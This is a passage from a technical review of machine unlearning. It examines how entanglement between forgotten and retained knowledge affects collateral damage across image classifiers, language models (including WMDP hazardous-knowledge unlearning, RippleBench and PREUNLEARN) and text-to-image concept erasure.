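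Accuracy on the retain set is a more direct measure of damage, and it gives weaker support. On CIFAR-10, seven of the eight algorithms lost more retain accuracy with the high-entanglement set, but the extra loss was always under 5 percentage points, and under 0.1 points for two of them. The eighth, SalUn, did worse with the low-entanglement set, where its retain accuracy was 91%, compared with almost 100% with the high-entanglement set. SalUn trains the weights most relevant to the forget images on wrong labels.

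The differences were larger on Tiny ImageNet. With one of the two networks, accuracy on the retained data was 98.9% after gradient ascent on the low-entanglement set and 80.4% after gradient ascent on the high-entanglement set. But none of the algorithms removed much of the low-entanglement set, since accuracy on it was still above 99% in every case. Zhao and colleagues tuned each algorithm for the best overall score, so these results don't compare restrictions of equal strength.

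### How selective gradient masking separates a topic

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues published an experiment that varied the model while keeping the forget set, the retain set and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment counted as adjacent knowledge, and everything else was the retain set. Because the topic's size and frequency were the same for every model, neither can explain a difference between them.

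They used selective gradient masking to separate biology from the rest to different degrees. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed this technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) for another purpose, to gather a topic's knowledge in a few weights that a developer can delete after training.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for biology. In these models that was 1 of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each word's representation.
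2. When the model trains on a biology article, it uses all its weights to predict the text, and the training algorithm computes a gradient for all of them. The algorithm then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from the article.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off. The rest of the network has to learn to predict those articles without them.
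4. For the remaining nine tenths, training is normal and every weight can change.

The last step could teach some biology to the unreserved weights, because an article on medicine contains plenty of it. Shilov and colleagues tested for this kind of leak using two languages and found little. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved some weights for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled so that it went through normal training. With the reserved weights switched off, the model was only about as good at Spanish as a normal model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. This is probably because the model relies on the reserved weights once they are good at Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts those weights. To check this, Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish changed the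 reserved weights much more than English did.

Wybitul and colleagues didn't delete the reserved weights. They trained one model normally throughout and used masking in the others for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They put the normal training first because scattering even a few masked steps throughout would have separated biology substantially, through the same effect that kept Spanish in place.

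To check that the masking had worked, they compared the models' final-layer representations of biology articles and other articles using three measures, including the entanglement score. On all three, biology moved further from the rest as masking increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an even series. Biology also separated from the adjacent articles, about two thirds as much as from the retain set. Adjacent and retained articles, which the masking treated alike, drifted apart too, but three to four times less.

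### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to all six models: RMU, the weighted version of gradient difference, and weight divergence regularisation. The last of these trains the model on the retain set while rewarding it for moving its weights away from their starting values. It uses no biology articles, so the model presumably loses its knowledge of biology because nothing in the training maintains it.

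The table compares the damage in the most separated models, those with at least 60% masking, with the damage in the model that had only normal training. Each model was measured at the point where its prediction loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means its perplexity on biology was about 1.5 times its original value.

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
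|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient difference | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times smaller, but error bars overlap | Smaller, but error bars overlap |

Weighted gradient difference gives the clearest evidence. With this method, the models fall into the same two groups by damage as they do by the measures of separation. A side effect of masking that grew steadily with the number of masked steps should have made the damage fall more evenly. This method also did about four times less damage to adjacent knowledge, which is probably the result that matters most to a developer. A biology restriction is most likely to harm medicine and chemistry, and none of the three methods trains on the adjacent articles to protect them.

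The result for weight divergence could be noise if taken alone, although its averages fall in the expected order. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking is an exception. It was damaged about as little as the most separated models, even though its representations were still in the more entangled group. RMU's damage was also roughly a hundred times smaller than that of weight divergence, so the choice of method matters far more than a fourfold difference from entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage to adjacent knowledge under RMU may be too small to show an order.

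However, equal loss may not mean that the same amount of knowledge was removed. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU on a model of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, 50 steps of further training restored its biology performance to normal. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 steps. RMU may do little damage partly because the forgetting it causes is shallow.

The error bars also don't capture variation between training runs, because they come from running each unlearning method five times on the same model, and there is only one model at each level of masking. Two models trained the same way might differ in how well they withstand unlearning, so the exception at 20% could be a quirk of that particular model. Training several models at each level would help settle this, and should be feasible at this size.

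### What else the masking changes

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may change more than entanglement. Most obviously, masking gathers biology into a small, fixed set of weights as well as separating its representations. They treat the location of knowledge as a separate hypothesis about what makes unlearning easy, but their models differ in both location and entanglement. A model could encode biology very differently from history and still spread it across all its weights, and this experiment can't show whether unlearning biology from such a model would do little damage to its other capabilities. The distinction matters less if entanglement includes shared weights, as it does in their definition.

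The masked models may also start with less knowledge of biology, since most of it had to fit into such a small part of the network. Wybitul and colleagues allow for different starting points by measuring the rise in each model's own loss. But a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that started with less knowledge.

Separating a topic itself reduces general capability, a loss the fourfold figure leaves out because it counts only the damage from unlearning. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, masking throughout training and then deleting the biology weights left the model about as good on general topics as a normal model trained with 5% less compute. A developer might gladly accept that loss if they expected to remove biology later, but otherwise it would bring no benefit.

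The results may also not apply to the models people use. The models tested are far smaller, and biology is a much larger share of their training text than a hazardous specialism would be of a commercial model's. The experiment measures only how well the models predict text, so a fourfold difference in added loss doesn't necessarily mean four times as many wrong answers about medicine.

Even so, this is much better evidence than the image experiment. The models learned from the same text and had to forget the same topic by the same methods, and the damage was compared at the same rise in loss. Something about the internal structure of the masked models made unlearning less damaging, and separation is the most natural explanation.

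### Facts that share a passage

Entanglement can also come from how the training text arranges facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by teaching models the same facts in different arrangements. One of their two datasets contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956. In one version, each fact had its own short text. In another, a paragraph blended all the facts about a person. A further version kept the paragraph but gave each fact its own sentence. Every version came in three paraphrases.

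They then tried to make the models forget 100 facts chosen at random, so a typical paragraph contained some facts to forget and others to keep. They used gradient ascent and a task-vector method. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the facts to be forgotten, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

The score measures how much of the knowledge the model should keep survives as it forgets the target facts. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, so the unlearning isn't selective, and higher scores are better. The table gives each model's range of scores across both methods, each run with either one or three descriptions of every fact to forget.

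| How the model learned the facts | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact in its own text | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| One blended paragraph per person | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 | 0.54–0.58 |
| One paragraph, one fact per sentence | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.59 |

Blending the facts removed most of the selectivity in every model. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, by the time the average probability of the facts to be forgotten had fallen to 0.10, the probability of the facts to be kept had fallen to 0.11. The results were similar on the other dataset, which extends the set of invented authors from *TOFU*, except that gradient ascent on Llama 2 stayed somewhat selective at 0.58.

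Giving each fact its own sentence, while keeping the facts in the same paragraph and about the same person, restored most of the lost selectivity in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 but only about a quarter of it in Qwen3. So in Llama 2 and Gemma 2, mixing facts within a sentence seems to have reduced selectivity more than putting them in the same passage did.

Unlearning still damaged the other facts when entanglement was lower. When each fact had its own text, Llama 2 gave the facts an average probability of about 0.68 before unlearning. Gradient ascent that cut the targeted facts to 0.10 also cut the others to between 0.15 and 0.18. Gradient ascent is a crude method that does nothing to protect the retained facts. But Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with gradient difference, which does protect them, and blended paragraphs again gave the least selective results.

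They also tried removing everything about ten people, so that the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs. This was more selective than removing single facts from blended paragraphs, and scored 0.55 to 0.60 across the three models. Making a model forget someone's home address but remember their career may therefore be harder than making it forget them completely.

The same study shows that repetition matters separately from entanglement. When every fact had its own text in a single wording, gradient ascent on Gemma 2 scored 0.57. The score fell to 0.52 when the facts to forget appeared in three wordings, and rose to 0.69 when the facts to keep appeared in three. That range is about as wide as the effect of blending, so frequency could plausibly explain any difference between two real topics.

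Wu and colleagues changed the text but did not measure the representations, so the link between the two is a guess. They suggest that a model trained on blended paragraphs may store everything about a person under the person's name, which would make it hard to remove one fact alone. They also used fine-tuning to teach the facts to models that were already trained, and it is unknown whether the pattern holds for knowledge from the original training. If it does, the blended paragraphs are probably the more realistic case, since facts in encyclopedias and newspapers rarely appear in separate texts.

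### Facts in both the forgotten and retained documents

The overlap is more extreme in *DUSK*, where sixty invented professors appear both in the document to be forgotten and in four documents to be retained. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tried to remove the first with nine unlearning methods. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct wording, and compared scores for the shared professors with scores for those who appear only in the retained documents.

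Retraining without the unwanted document barely changed the score for the shared professors, which went from 98.6 to 98.3. The four remaining documents were enough to teach the model about them, so the much larger losses after unlearning come from the method and not from the missing text. Plain gradient ascent cut the score for shared professors by 48% relative to the retrained model, and the score for the others by 38%. Subtracting a task vector cut them by 37% and 19%. The shared professors lost more under eight of the nine methods, and under RMU both groups lost about 25%. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by only 1% to 12%.

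The loss for professors outside the forgotten document is not very informative by itself, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method only once that group's score had dropped below 70. The gap between the two groups is more informative, but it could be biased in either direction. The shared professors appear in four retained documents and the others in only one, so repetition should have protected the shared professors. But they also started from a higher score and had further to fall. After unlearning, they still scored higher than the other group under four of the nine methods. The safest reading is that unlearning cancelled most or all of the advantage that repetition had given them.

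None of the methods achieved complete forgetting, despite this damage. The score for professors who appear only in the unwanted document was 83.8 before unlearning and between 24 and 55 afterward, compared with 5.2 in the retrained model. Four of the methods were designed to protect the retained documents, either by training on them or by keeping the model's predictions on them steady. Those documents contain the same sixty professors, but the score for these professors still fell by 35% to 46%.

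## Which knowledge suffers when a real topic is unlearned from a language model?

In *DUSK*, the experimenters knew exactly which document contained each fact about the invented professors. No such list exists for a real topic, because a model learns it during its original training from an unknown number of documents. No one can say in advance what else depends on it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where the clearest losses were in closely related subjects.

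### Virology and the 57-subject average

The usual test is the WMDP ("Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy") benchmark of Li and colleagues. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have helped attackers. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

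To check what other knowledge a model had lost, the researchers used MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary maths to law.

The 2024 results looked very good. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 28.2%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.9% to 57.5%. Li and colleagues had already described MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched" by CUT, the method in an earlier version of their paper. CUT works much like RMU, but it uses a direction meant to represent inexperience instead of a random one. It finds that direction by subtracting the model's representation of "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject from its representation of "You are a novice at" the same subject.

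The table gives accuracy on individual subjects, in per cent, before and after CUT for Zephyr and a larger model, Yi 34B. Li and colleagues report that RMU also harmed knowledge of virology and computer security.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (target) | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| Hazardous chemistry (not a target) | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |
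| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in both models, while Zephyr's college biology score fell by 0.7 points, or one question out of 144. So the method damaged only the part of biology closest to the target. Computer security scores likewise fell far more than college computer science scores in both models.

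Yi lost more than Zephyr in three of the four harmless subjects, but its size may not be the reason. Li and colleagues tuned the weight on protecting harmless text separately for each model, choosing 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi.

A developer who looked only at the average score could wipe out a model's knowledge of virology without noticing, because virology is just one of 57 subjects. If all subjects count equally, a fall of 29.5 points in virology lowers the average by 29.5/57, or about 0.5 points. If every question counts equally, the average falls by only 0.35 points, because just 166 of the roughly 14,000 questions are on virology. That is less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points for a test of that length.

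The same arithmetic applies to newer methods with a smaller reported fall in the MMLU average, so the average can't show whether they spared the subjects nearest the restricted topic. Turani and colleagues' method leaves the weights alone and rotates the model's representation whenever a request resembles the hazardous text. It cut Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions to 26.5%, a little lower than RMU did, and the MMLU average fell by only 0.85 points. But an average fall of 0.85 points across 57 subjects is a total of 48 points, and computer security would need to lose only 38 to drop from 63% to the 25% expected from guessing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU with slightly higher MMLU accuracy, though still below that of the original models.

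With cruder methods, virology did no worse than the average subject, even though it was closest to the target. Li and colleagues tried selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. It cut Zephyr's MMLU average by 17 points but virology by only 12, and accuracy on hazardous biology was still 55%. LLMU, another early method, cut the average by 13 points and virology by 12. Entanglement may therefore be easiest to see with fairly precise methods, because they do less general damage that could obscure it.

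### Removing law, economics and physics

Li and colleagues also used CUT to remove three ordinary subjects, law, economics and physics, from Zephyr, which allows a rough comparison between topics. They chose these subjects because each seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU, and took the forget text from openly licensed textbooks. For each topic they also tracked closely related subjects that the model should have retained. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning.

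| Topic removed | Accuracy on the topic | Related subject | Accuracy on the related subject | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

Before unlearning, Zephyr scored only about 10 points above guessing in mathematics, so its score there had little room to fall. A fairer comparison is the share of its points above the 25% guessing level that Zephyr lost in each related subject. That share was 11% in mathematics, 43% in econometrics and 84% in jurisprudence.

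This order fits the hypothesis. Jurisprudence is part of law, econometrics applies statistics to economic data, and mathematics is used far beyond physics. But Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement, so the ranking relies on human judgment about which subjects are close, and the knowledge-editing studies showed that this judgment can be wrong. The result for law also depends on what the developer counts as law, since someone who includes jurisprudence would call the same experiment a success.

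Removing law also lowered the MMLU average the most, by 7.8 points. Law questions make up roughly 12% of the test and account for at most about half of that fall. The rest is still larger than the whole fall from removing economics or physics.

### Damage by distance from hazardous biology

MMLU contains only a few subjects close to any one target, so it gives a coarse picture of how damage spreads. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a finer test built from Wikipedia. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 assigned a topic to each WMDP biology question, such as *Bacillus anthracis* for a question about how anthrax produces its toxin. For each of the 584 resulting topics, the researchers retrieved the thousand most similar Wikipedia articles, and Claude wrote five questions about each article. The finished test has 352,961 questions.

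They used it on published versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had applied eight different unlearning methods. All eight methods reduced accuracy most on articles close to the hazardous topics and less on articles further away. Gradient difference and a method called TAR caused steep losses at every distance, while accuracy recovered smoothly with distance after a method called ELM. Earlier work had tested the same methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

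The measure of distance is noisy. The articles closest to "Agent Orange", the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, include one about an album of that name and one about blood oranges. Such errors mix distant articles with near ones, so the true decline with distance is probably steeper than the measured one.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B and got nearly identical curves. They conclude that the pattern of damage depends on the method, not the model. But the curves may also match because the models learned biology from much the same text and so organise it in similar ways. In that case entanglement would still matter, but it would not differ enough between these models to change the curves.

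They also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. They suspect that unlearning suppresses particular phrasings and leaves the underlying concepts intact. The sources of the texts and questions may explain part of this gap, which would be less worrying. The forget text for biology included the research papers from which Li and colleagues had drawn the WMDP questions. The new questions come from Wikipedia, which also supplied the text that RMU protects.

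Some of the intended forgetting may itself be spillover. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any longer word in the correct answer to each WMDP question appeared anywhere in the forget text. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of those matches were coincidental. If a model can no longer answer a question whose subject never came up in the forget text, the damage has spread from something else. The developer wanted this spread, but RMU cannot distinguish it from unwanted spread, so a method that affects hazardous facts absent from the forget text will probably affect some harmless ones too.

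### One hundred forget sets

These results cover only a handful of topics. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, ran the same kind of experiment on a hundred forget sets. They grouped Wikipedia passages by subject into ten clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They unlearned each set separately in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

They used three unlearning methods. The first was plain gradient ascent, and the second was negative preference optimisation, a gentler alternative from Zhang and colleagues. The third, UNDIAL, trains the model to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with lower scores for the words it should forget. They kept the settings fixed within each combination of model and method, so only the content of the forget set varied.

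Su and colleagues measured damage as a text's perplexity after unlearning divided by its perplexity before. They compared the forgotten passages, other passages in the same cluster, and passages in the other nine clusters. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.80 times on other passages in the same cluster, and 2.42 times on the other clusters. Average damage followed the same order for all six combinations of model and method.

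The damage depended heavily on the method. Gradient ascent on Qwen multiplied perplexity on the forgotten passages by 12.85. The two gentler methods multiplied it by only 1.05 to 1.65, so they may have removed almost nothing.

To compare runs that forgot by different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\ln(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}$$

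where PPL is perplexity, $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is the text that should have survived. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the text suffered as much as the forget set did. Putting Llama's averages into the formula gives about 0.81 for the same subject (ln 3.80 / ln 5.20) and 0.54 for the other subjects. So passages on unrelated subjects suffered more than half as much as the passages that gradient ascent was aimed at.

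Dividing this way makes runs comparable only if damage grows in proportion to forgetting. Young's theory suggests it may not, since a careful method can cause some forgetting before it does any damage.

To check whether Llama also answered fewer questions correctly, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested it on them before and after gradient ascent.

| Passages | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
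|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy on questions follows the same order, but the differences are much smaller. Perplexity on the forgotten passages rose fivefold, but accuracy on questions about them fell by only about 9 points, and the model still answered over half of them correctly. Accuracy fell less than a point more on questions about the same subject than on questions about other subjects. In the one setting where Su and colleagues checked answers, distance considerably affected how well the model predicted text but hardly affected which questions it could answer about the surviving passages.

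Unlearning some of the ten subjects also did broader damage to the rest, and some subjects were more easily damaged whichever one was the target. Gradient ascent seems a poor method for studying these differences, because it does so much damage everywhere. It would be more useful to know whether they persist under a method like RMU, which Su and colleagues did not test.

### Predicting the damage before unlearning

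Su and colleagues then tried to predict $\rho$ from the text alone. They described each pair of forget set and evaluation set with 80 numbers, such as the length of the passages, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the two sets. They measured that distance with a small, separate model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so they didn't need the gradients of the model they were going to unlearn. They trained three standard statistical models on the 80 numbers: a linear regression and two that combine many decision trees.

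The researchers trained the predictors on eight of nine subjects, predicted the damage from unlearning the ninth, and repeated this for each subject. The best predictor for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage. On a tenth subject, set aside completely, the best predictor explained 58% to 89%.

Those figures slightly overstate what a developer could achieve, because a developer would have to choose a predictor before seeing which one did best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the linear regression explained 75% of the variation on the tenth subject, while one of the tree-based models explained only 26%.

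A developer might only need to know which forget sets are riskiest, not exactly how much damage each would do. Su and colleagues report that the predicted and actual rankings correlated at up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL and at least 0.51 for negative preference optimisation. However, a later check on Llama, which they describe as using the same procedure, lists correlations of only 0.54 to 0.59 for the full predictor. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Even with the lower correlations, the predictor would be useful for deciding which forget sets to examine first, but not for approving one without a test.

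The distance between the average forgotten passage and the average evaluated passage was the strongest single predictor of damage. The further apart the two sets were, the less damage unlearning did. This supports the hypothesis, and it meets the requirement that researchers measure entanglement separately from the damage. But the distances come from a different model, so they measure how similar the subject matter is, which is not quite the same as how much the unlearned model's own representations overlap.

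In the check on Llama, distance was only part of the explanation for gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. The average positions alone gave correlations of 0.43 and 0.35 respectively, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for the full set of features. For UNDIAL, the other features added nothing.

Unlearning tended to do more damage when the passages in the forget set closely resembled one another. Like the editing results of Huang and colleagues, this seems to conflict with the entanglement score, which is lower for tightly packed sets. The score may measure the distance between two topics well enough but handle their spread wrongly, at least for language models.

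### Losses that general tests miss

Even facts that seem unrelated to the target can be close to it inside the model. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, took facts from Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and things. A model that had to forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, for example, might have to remember where he was born. They chose only facts to remember whose answers were more than three links away from the forgotten answer, so that the model could not work out one from the other.

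They then compared the model's representations of the retained and forgotten questions. After unlearning, the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter. So even though all these facts were distant from the forgotten ones in the database, those closer to them in the model had lower answer probabilities. These probabilities are only from after unlearning, though, so the more similar facts may have started out lower. The range of similarities was also narrow, with averages of 0.61 for the most similar quarter and 0.48 for the least similar.

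Dahal and colleagues tested their method on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning 200 real entities from Wikipedia. The score on the targets fell from 79.6 to 50.9. The score on neighbouring facts, which the method was meant to preserve, fell further, from 90.7 to 57.7. The score on a general test of factual knowledge rose slightly, from 53.5 to 55.3, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the damage.

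The general test was especially uninformative here because Dahal and colleagues had drawn the retain set from RWKU's own tests of general ability, so they had trained the model to keep the abilities they later measured. They had included nothing to protect neighbouring facts. Their method protects those facts when it has a list of them, but RWKU does not come with a database that could supply the list.

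In RWKU, gradient ascent did much less harm to the neighbours, whose score only fell to 85.3. But it also removed less of the target knowledge, leaving the score on the targets at 61.3. The more thorough method lowered the target score by another 10 points and the neighbour score by another 28. Because these are different methods, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer applied one of them more aggressively.

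Ko and colleagues (2025) looked for losses of this kind and called them "knowledge holes". According to Su and colleagues' summary, scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, can stay high after unlearning has badly damaged other knowledge, both in the target's subject and in distant ones. That fits the arithmetic for virology, but separate scores for each subject would not fully solve the problem, because a hole can lie in a part of a subject that the benchmark's questions don't cover.

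Testing more neighbours would therefore help, but only if the tester knows where damage is likely. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looks for this damage by comparing a model's internal features before and after unlearning. On models unlearned with RMU, this method detected side effects better than random guessing and a simple baseline. Unlike Su and colleagues' predictor, it can only be used after the developer has unlearned the topic, so it can't help the developer avoid the damage beforehand.

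### Connections within the topic, and popularity

Entanglement within the forget set also affects what a model forgets. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* tested unlearning on facts from the Harry Potter novels and from Wikipedia articles on US senators. Well-connected facts survived training on substitute text more often than other facts did, but survived gradient ascent less often. The paper linked two characters if they appeared in the same chapter and two politicians if the same article mentioned both. A question scored higher for connectedness if it named more people, or people closer to the most prominent ones.

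Before any unlearning, the models answered the high-scoring questions better, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The study's explanation for the later reversal is that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly, while substitute text hides the answers but leaves the connections between them in place.

To test whether the connections cause the difference, the study reworded questions to raise or lower their scores without changing their meaning. For example, it might replace a pronoun with the name of a secondary character. The table shows the average share of factually correct answers before and after the rewording, for each unlearning method.

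| Change to the question | After training on substitute text | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Score raised | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Score lowered | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

This is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because rewriting a question doesn't change how the model stores the fact. Naming an extra character also adds a clue to the question. But a clue should help after either kind of unlearning, so it doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell after gradient ascent.

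The reversal complicates any comparison between topics. At the same settings, gradient ascent may remove a well-connected topic more thoroughly than an isolated one, in which case some of the extra damage would come from stronger forgetting. Substitute text could bias the comparison the other way, because removing a well-connected topic might appear to do little damage when the model had not really forgotten it.

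Borisiuk and colleagues (2026), cited in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, argue that a fact's popularity is itself a barrier to unlearning it. If popular facts require stronger unlearning, removing them could do more damage even when they are no more entangled than obscure ones.

In a possibly related result, Dahal and colleagues found that commonsense knowledge, such as what an object is used for, was much harder to unlearn than specific facts from Wikidata. Commonsense knowledge appears in very many training documents and is also connected to almost all other knowledge, so the difficulty could come from its frequency, its entanglement or both.

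Wybitul and colleagues held popularity constant in their Wikipedia experiment, but none of these studies did. Dahal and colleagues left out the most obscure entities, and Su and colleagues took all their passages from Wikipedia, which covers only subjects that have attracted some attention.

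## Do image generators show the same pattern?

Text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written prompts, offer a separate test of the hypothesis. Developers may want such a model to stop drawing nudes or imitating a living artist, and researchers have built many methods for doing this. Damage to other concepts is also easier to measure than in a language model. If a developer removes horses, an automatic classifier can label a few hundred pictures and count how many donkeys are still recognisable. Random guessing also inflates scores less, because a random choice among 65 labels is right less than 2% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option test.

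### Erasing a concept

These models start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step the model predicts which part of the current image is noise, and the prompt influences that prediction. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use a frozen copy of the original model to make two predictions, one with the prompt "horse" and one with no prompt. The difference between them is what the word contributes. Their method, ESD, then trains the model so that its prediction for the concept $c$ becomes

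$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x, c) = \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the noisy image and $\eta$ sets the strength. The word "horse" now steers the picture away from horses.

The side effects depend on which weights the developer trains. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, the model lost Van Gogh's style for prompts that named him, and other artists' styles barely changed. When they trained the other layers, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles.

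Later studies found that the damage falls mostly on similar concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" cut accuracy on wine glasses from over 90% to under 50% with every method tested. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found little strong damage to unrelated concepts, except two that the model already drew poorly. Those two got worse whichever concept the researchers erased, so concepts that a model knows poorly may be easily damaged even when they aren't entangled with the target.

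*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image models. Before erasure, a classifier recognised 85% of pictures of things that look like the target, such as tigers when the target is cats. One method, Receler, cut recognisable pictures of the target to 8% and of its lookalikes to 65%. Another, UCE, left the lookalikes at 83%, but the model still drew the target 42% of the time. When the researchers erased cats and added tigers and panthers to the retain set, the model partly regained its ability to draw those big cats. But the more similar animals they added, the more likely the model was to draw cats again.

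Entanglement can also make removal incomplete. *HOSE* (2026), a more recent method, only partly erased "cassette player", and the paper attributes this to the concept's overlap with other electronic devices.

### The overlap coefficient and the erasure bound

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can avoid this trade-off. They treat each concept as a region in the space of the model's representations. The horse region contains the representation of every prompt that makes the model draw a horse, plus everything within a small distance $\rho$ of those points. The overlap coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region $R_u$ that other concepts also occupy:

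$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c\big)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

It is 0 if the target shares nothing and 1 if other concepts cover its whole region. Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples:

1. They choose ten concepts related to the target and run 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word. They record the representation at a middle layer, halfway through the removal of noise.
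2. They keep as neighbours the concepts whose average representation is close to the target's.
3. They set $\rho$ to the median distance between the target's own points.
4. The estimate is the share of the target's points that have at least one neighbour's point within $\rho$.

This method uses only the original model, so it measures entanglement separately from the damage. It also counts individual points, which avoids the entanglement score's problem with sets that have the same average but don't overlap.

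The bound concerns robust erasure, which means that the probability of drawing the target is at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, including prompts that never name it. If $\gamma$ is the most that the representations of other concepts may shift on average, then

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

In words, other concepts must shift more if they share more of the target's region, or if the developer removes the target more thoroughly.

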